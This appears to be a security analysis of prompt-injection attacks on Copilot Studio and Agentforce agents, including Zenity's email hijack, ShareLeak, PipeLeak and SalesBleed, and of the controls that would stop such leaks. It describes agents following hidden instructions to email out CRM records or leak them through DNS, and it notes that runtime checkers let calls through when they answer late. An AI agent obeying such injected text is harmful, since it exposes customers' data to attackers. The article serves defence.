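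In his July 2025 commentary for Office 365 IT Pros, Tony Redmond took Zenity's report seriously despite his suspicion of such research. He expects Microsoft to remain responsible for dealing with prompt injection, partly because other software companies can work only with the data and connections that Microsoft provides. He also wants organisations to limit who may build agents and to review each agent before publishing it, though he thinks banning agents would be an overreaction.

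Dividing responsibility this way fits the evidence better than blaming either side alone. A maker can't change how the platform passes a stranger's email to the model, and Microsoft can't know whether a particular firm's agent needs to write to outsiders. Bargury is more pessimistic. He told Mitchell's publication that this kind of hijacking is inherent to AI agents and "not a vulnerability you can fix". If he is right, Microsoft and its customers will have to manage the risk indefinitely.

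### What the researchers had to gain

Zenity sells protection against the attack it demonstrated. In September 2025, weeks after the Black Hat talk, it launched a product that can block an agent's tool calls inside Copilot Studio, as Business Wire reported. Zenity (2026) announced in August that it had raised another $125 million. A frightening demonstration helps sell such a product, which is a reason to be cautious about claims such as "entire CRM databases".

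Zenity also has reasons to stay on good terms with Microsoft. Seven months before it reported the flaw, Zenity (2024) announced that Microsoft's venture fund, M12, had led an investment in the company, and said the two would work on a joint sales strategy. Zenity benefits most commercially if customers see Copilot Studio as worth using but unsafe without extra security.

The timing of the disclosure makes Capsule's commercial interest even clearer. Capsule published the ShareLeak flaw on 15 April 2026, the day it came out of stealth with $7 million in funding, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026). Its product checks what agents do while they are running. SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the flaw as part of the launch. Microsoft had patched the flaw on its own servers three months earlier, so customers didn't need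 that time to protect themselves. Capsule may have had other reasons to wait, but the delay gave it a striking example for its launch.

Microsoft and McKinsey also had a commercial reason to present the original agent as a success, because McKinsey had announced an alliance with Microsoft to build Copilot Studio agents for clients.

### Which findings Microsoft has confirmed

Outside confirmation is more valuable when the source of a finding has a commercial interest in it, though that interest doesn't make the finding false. The confirmation is stronger for ShareLeak than for the email attack, because Microsoft itself supplied ShareLeak's public record in MITRE's CVE database. For the email attack, the dates, the critical rating and the bounty all come from Zenity's timeline. Microsoft's statement to Cybersecurity Dive supports the basic account, and Microsoft does not appear to have disputed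 the details.

| Finding | Main support |
|---|---|
| Zenity reported working techniques, which later stopped working | Microsoft's statement and Zenity's account |
| The replica emailed out dozens of CRM records | Zenity's article and video |
| McKinsey's real agent accepted any email | Zenity's reading of Microsoft's video |
| More than 3,000 public agents could reveal their tools | Zenity alone |
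| ShareLeak could expose sensitive data to someone without an account | Microsoft's public record |
| A safety mechanism flagged ShareLeak but the data still left | Capsule's testing |
| Some real firms have agents that could leak data by email | Microsoft's observations of customers' agents |

No independent group appears to have repeated Zenity's test, and Microsoft's fix now prevents anyone from repeating it with the original emails. Tenable and Capsule got other Copilot Studio agents to disclose customer data through different channels. All three companies sell security products, but because separate teams found the weakness in different agents, it is unlikely to be specific to Zenity's replica.

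## Which controls would have kept the records in?

Limiting the agent's outgoing email to the firm's own staff would have stopped Zenity's attack, because all four of the researchers' emails relied on a reply to an outside address. Most of the other controls would have worked only under certain conditions.

| Control | Zenity's emails it would have stopped | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of senders | All four | The attacker can't pose as a listed sender |
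| CRM lookup limited to the sender's account | The fourth | Code chooses the account, not the model |
| Recipients limited to staff | All four | The limit covers every address field |
| Data policy separating Salesforce from email | The fourth | The firm gives up the agent's normal work |
| Human approval of outside mail | All four | The approver notices the problem |
| Runtime check | All four | The checker recognises the harmful call and answers in time |
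| Logs | None | Someone reads them in time to stop later emails |

### Who can start the agent

An agent's maker can restrict its email trigger to certain senders. According to Microsoft's instructions, makers edit a trigger's parameters in Power Automate, the company's tool for building automated flows, and the email trigger has a field for the sender's address. The filter runs before the model reads anything, so an attacker can't persuade the agent to ignore it.

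A firm can let only emails from known contacts start the agent and have an employee handle the rest, since blocking all unknown senders would shut new customers out of a public inbox. This would have kept Zenity's emails from starting the agent, but the agent would save less work, especially if it mostly handled new inquiries, as McKinsey's reportedly did.

An attacker could also forge a known customer's address, since the basic email protocol lets senders put any address in the "From" line. Receiving mail systems use three standards to catch this:

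- **SPF** tests whether the message came from a server that the domain's owner has authorised.
- **DKIM** tests a digital signature that the sending system attached to the message.
- **DMARC** tests whether either result matches the domain in the "From" line, and tells the receiving system what the domain's owner wants done with failures.

If Harrow Lines has published a strict DMARC policy and the firm's mail system enforces it, a forged Harrow Lines email should never reach the agent. If Harrow Lines has no such policy, the forgery may get through, and it will then pass the trigger's filter because the sender's address is on the filter's list. None of these standards helps when an attacker has broken into the manager's real mailbox.

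### What the agent can look up

The next control limits what the agent can fetch after a hostile email starts it. An ordinary step has to look up the sender's address among the CRM's contacts and pass the matching account number to the Salesforce tool. A fixed account number in the tool wouldn't work, because each email concerns a different customer.

With that limit, Zenity's fourth email would have produced no customer records, since the researchers' address matched no account. An attacker who forged the Harrow Lines manager's address could have reached only the Harrow Lines records. Stealing all the records of a firm with 10,000 customers would take 10,000 successful emails instead of 200, each from a different forged address.

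The limit has to fix which account the tool can open. Allowing one record per call isn't enough, because the agent in Tenable's test called its tool again for each customer. The accounts file needs a similar limit. Zenity used its third email to extract that file through the knowledge search, which a restriction on Salesforce wouldn't affect. A maker could remove the file from the agent's knowledge sources and have an ordinary step read only the row the request needs.

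Some genuine requests would fail under this rule. Harrow Lines' outside accountant might write from an address the CRM doesn't contain, or a parent company might ask about several subsidiaries. An employee would have to handle these requests.

### Where the agent can send email

If every message can go to the same address, such as a shared team mailbox, the maker can enter that address as a fixed value in the email tool. The "cc" and "bcc" fields also need fixed values, because in Microsoft's example of a harmful tool call, the email is addressed to the right customer but has the attacker's address in the "bcc" field.

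A firm can also enforce the limit in its mail system, with a rule that rejects messages from the agent's mailbox to outside addresses. A maker can't undo that rule by accident while editing the agent. The agent needs its own mailbox, because if it sends mail through its maker's account, the rule would also stop the maker from emailing anyone outside the firm.

*Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* recommends restricting outgoing email to the organisation's own domains for agents that read SharePoint forms. A list of approved customer addresses would have blocked the researchers' mail.ru address, but it would be weaker because one customer could still have received another's records.

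Restricting email does not stop data from leaving through other channels. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes SalesBleed, an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Zenity Labs, which published the attack on 24 September 2026, put hidden instructions in a public sales inquiry form. When an agent later processed the inquiry, it followed the instructions and collected company names and deal sizes. The data left through the domain name system (DNS), the service that turns web names into network addresses.

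An agent with a restricted email tool also needs limits on the links and images it can display, because these can leak data through DNS. In a DNS leak, the stolen data is part of a hostname under the attacker's domain, so looking up that name sends the data to the attacker's server. SalesBleed got around a Salesforce control that removes links to untrusted sites. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August.

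### Data policies

Administrators can set data policies for all of Power Platform, the family of Microsoft business tools that includes Copilot Studio. If a policy put the Salesforce and Outlook connectors in separate groups, no agent could read from one and send through the other.

The policy would have stopped the theft from Salesforce, but it would also have stopped the agent's ordinary work, which needs both connectors. It applies regardless of who receives the email. Exempting this agent would make the theft possible again. The accounts file could leak with or without the exemption, because the agent can search it without the Salesforce connector.

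Separating connectors makes more sense for agents that don't need to send email. A data policy can catch an email tool left over from testing when the agent can also access the CRM.

Another policy stops makers from adding event triggers. Microsoft's *Data policy example* gives data exfiltration as one reason to use it. Without its trigger, Zenity's agent would not have responded to any of the four emails, or to emails from customers. A large organisation can apply different policies to different environments, Microsoft's term for separate workspaces. It might forbid triggers where any employee can build an agent and allow them in an environment that its security staff review. Since Microsoft describes the policy as preventing makers from adding triggers, administrators should also look for agents that already have one.

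### PipeLeak and the dispute over human approval

If an agent has to write to outsiders, an employee can approve each message before it is sent. Copilot Studio's chat confirmation can't do this for an agent started by email, so the maker would have to add a workflow step that sends the draft to a named employee and waits for an answer.

Salesforce and Capsule Security disagreed about this control after Capsule found PipeLeak, an attack on Agentforce. Capsule published it alongside ShareLeak in April 2026. The attacker put instructions in a public sales inquiry form. When an employee later asked the agent to review the inquiry, the agent fetched customer data with the GetLeadsInformation function and emailed it out. CSO Online reports that one form submission could extract many records. The employee saw no sign that data had left.

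Salesforce had already fixed ForcedLeak, an earlier Agentforce leak that the security company Noma Labs disclosed in September 2025, by restricting the web addresses an agent could use. PipeLeak avoided this restriction by using the agent's email tool.

Salesforce at first called the way the data left "configuration-specific" and pointed to its optional setting for human confirmation. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, objected, telling VentureBeat, "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent." After VentureBeat's article appeared, Salesforce said it had fixed the scenario Capsule described and that confirmation was now on by default for email actions, according to Claw Times.

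Salesforce's *Security Advisories* show that it began requiring confirmation for changes to customers' contact details on 14 August 2025, the same month that Zenity presented its attack on Einstein, which altered such details. On 25 August, Salesforce extended the requirement to eight more actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password. It also advised its customers to require confirmation for sensitive actions they had built themselves.

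The new default may not cover those custom actions. Adversa AI's *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks* warns that they can send email without confirmation unless someone turns the setting on for each one. A firm with its own email action should check whether it requires confirmation.

Whether confirmation works also depends on who is asked. In PipeLeak, an employee would be asked and could refuse to send a batch of customer records to a stranger. In a chat like the one Tenable attacked, the agent would be asking the attacker, who would approve.

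Paz is right that approving every operation would remove most of the benefit of an agent. If a firm received 500 customer emails a day and each led to three tool calls, an employee would have to approve 1,500 calls. At 20 seconds each, that would take eight hours and 20 minutes. But his objection is much weaker if only messages to outside recipients need approval. If one email in ten required such a message, the employee would have 50 approvals a day, which would take about 17 minutes.

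Paz has a commercial reason to stress the drawbacks of human approval, because his company sells an automated alternative. VentureBeat recommended human approval of external messages as a temporary measure for Agentforce.

For approval to work, the employee needs to see the full message and the actual recipient. A summary written by the agent isn't enough, because the attacker may have influenced the summary too. People also stop reading carefully when nearly every request is harmless. A workflow can help by marking recipients who don't appear in the CRM, which would have made the mail.ru address stand out.

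### Runtime checks

A runtime check inspects an agent's planned tool call before it runs and can block it. Microsoft announced a public preview of this feature for Copilot Studio in September 2025, months after Zenity's test, so the test agent couldn't have used it. General release was scheduled for 10 December 2025, according to a Microsoft notice reposted by itelio, but Microsoft's setup instructions still carry a preview label.

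An administrator can connect Copilot Studio to a checker, which can be Microsoft Defender, another company's product or one the organisation has built. Before each tool call, Copilot Studio sends the checker the recent messages, the results of earlier tools, the tool's name, the planned inputs and the agent's stated reason for the call. The checker returns "allow" or "block". For Zenity's fourth email, it could have detected that the agent had just fetched dozens of customer records and was about to send them to mail.ru.

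In a January post, Microsoft (2026) described an attack very similar to Zenity's. A finance agent reads every message sent to an invoice address and has tools for updating a CRM and sending email. An outsider sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions to search the agent's knowledge source for sensitive information and email the results. Defender blocks the search, so the agent never retrieves the information. Microsoft presents this as a scenario and gives no figures for how often Defender catches such attacks or blocks genuine requests.

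#### When the checker doesn't answer

The checker has one second to answer. If it misses that limit, the email would go out unchecked, because the agent then assumes approval, according to Microsoft's announcement.

Administrators can now choose what happens when the checker is late or returns an error, according to Microsoft's setup instructions. The default is "Allow the agent to respond", and the alternative is "Block the query". However, according to a note further down the same page and Microsoft's guidance for developers, the tool still runs if the checker doesn't answer within one second. Both may predate the setting. An administrator who chooses "Block the query" should test it with a deliberately slow checker before relying on it.

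Even rare delays matter when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a checker blocks every theft it examines but responds too late for 1% of outgoing emails. The default setting lets those emails through, so an attacker who made 200 otherwise successful attempts could expect about two replies, or 100 records at 50 per reply. Blocking calls when the checker is late would prevent these leaks, but a fault in the checker could then stop every agent connected to it.

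#### What the checker looks for

Some products try to judge whether a tool call fits the agent's purpose, and Capsule's uses small language models to do this. VentureBeat quoted Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, saying that intent analysis "cannot always work". He prefers to monitor what agents do, which is the approach CrowdStrike sells. A language model that reads the attacker's message can also be fooled by it like the agent, as the injection classifiers were when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks.

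For the routing agent, it would be enough to use a much simpler service that compares each recipient with the account-owner table and blocks any address that isn't there. The service wouldn't need a model to guess anyone's intentions, and the attacker's wording wouldn't change the result. The lookup should take far less than a second, but the organisation would have to build and maintain the service.

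Copilot Studio also sends an outside checker the results of earlier tools, which can include the customer records, and organisations can't choose which parts it shares. Microsoft warns that the checker's provider may store or process this data in another region.

When the checker blocks a call, the agent stops and notifies the user, if there is one. A genuine customer whose email triggers a false alarm may therefore hear nothing. The block appears in the agent's activity history, and Defender raises an alert. But Microsoft classes that alert as "informational", so a busy security team might not look at it quickly.

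### Logs

Logs can't recover stolen records, but they can help someone stop a long attack sooner. If someone had disabled the agent after five unusual emails, an attacker taking 50 records per email would have obtained 250 records instead of 10,000.

The agent keeps its own activity history, and Microsoft Defender can also collect audit logs and raise alerts about suspicious behaviour. According to Directions on Microsoft (2025), the Defender runtime check also records agents' outgoing tool calls in Purview, Microsoft's compliance product. Those records should help an investigator identify which tool sent the data.

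The audit logs have gaps, however. Datadog Security Labs notes that Microsoft doesn't create its usual record when someone uses an agent without signing in. Datadog was writing about people, but an agent started by email has no signed-in user either, so its runs may also be missing. A firm should send the agent a test message and confirm that the run appears in the log.

The mail system records the recipient of every message, even if the agent's own log is incomplete. If an agent should write only to colleagues, a single message to an outside address justifies an alert. If it writes to customers, it might be useful to alert on addresses missing from the CRM, or on a sudden rise in the size or number of messages.

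### A redesign in which the model never chooses the recipient

The routing agent doesn't need most of the freedom that Zenity exploited. It only has to tell the right employee about a customer's request, and ordinary code can find that employee. The rebuilt Copilot Studio makes this easier because a workflow can run fixed steps before and after the model. In that version, the Harrow Lines complaint would go through these steps:

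1. The manager's email arrives and starts the workflow, which reads the sender's address.
2. A fixed step finds that address among the CRM's contacts and gets the Harrow Lines account number. If there is no match, the workflow sends the email to an employee and stops.
3. Another fixed step finds the account in the account-owner table and gets the representative's address.
4. The workflow fetches the Harrow Lines records from Salesforce.
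5. The model receives the email and those records. It has no tools or knowledge sources, and its only task is to write a summary.
6. The workflow sends the summary to the address from step 3.

Zenity's emails would have stopped at step 2 because their sender wasn't a customer. If the attacker got past that step by forging the manager's address, the model might follow the attacker's instructions and write out everything it had received. But it would have received only the Harrow Lines records, and the workflow would send them to the Harrow Lines representative, not to the attacker.

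McKinsey's agent had a harder task, because it chose a consultant by comparing the request with past engagements. The model could still make that choice by returning a staff number from a list. Code would then look up the consultant's email address and reject any number not on the list. An attacker might get the request sent to the wrong consultant, but couldn't add an outside recipient.

This design costs more to build and handles unusual requests less well. If the manager asks about two accounts, the model can't fetch the second one. A firm with an agent of the older kind would also have to rebuild it.

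#### Misleading the staff

An attacker could still use the workflow to deceive the representative. A forged email might get the model to write that Harrow Lines has a new accountant who needs the full account history, and to include the attacker's address. The attack would now depend on the representative, who might send the records without calling the customer because a request that came through the firm's own system looks more trustworthy than a stranger's email.

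An injected instruction could also make the model leave something out. It might describe an urgent complaint as resolved, so that nobody deals with it.

The workflow can make such deception easier to notice by attaching the original email under a fixed warning that the text came from outside, and by inserting the account details directly from the CRM without passing them through the model. Sending the summary as plain text with links removed would also prevent an image from leaking data when the representative opens the summary. The firm still needs a rule that staff confirm new bank details or requests for records by calling a phone number they already have.

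### An agent that has to reply to customers

A firm can't restrict an agent to internal mail if its job is to answer customers, so the main limit has to be on which records the agent can read. When the Harrow Lines manager writes, the workflow should give the model only the Harrow Lines account, and only the fields that customers may see, without internal notes or payment card numbers. Then, even if the model discloses everything it has, it won't reveal another customer's data.

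Code should still choose the recipient. It can send the reply to the manager's address as stored in the CRM and ignore any other address in the email, including the "Reply-To" line, which a sender can set to anything. If an attacker forges the manager's address, the reply goes to the real manager, who may wonder why she received it.

That protection fails if the agent can also change contact details, because an attacker could replace the manager's address and then ask for the records. An employee should approve such changes, or the customer should make them after signing in.

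A sender's address is weak proof of identity. Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* tells developers to classify each action as public or private, and to allow private ones only for verified users. An email agent could follow the same rule by answering general questions directly and replying to requests for account data with a link to a customer portal. The manager would have to sign in to see her invoice, which is slower than getting it by email. But an attacker who had broken into her mailbox would also have to get past the portal's sign-in, and would then reach only the Harrow Lines account.
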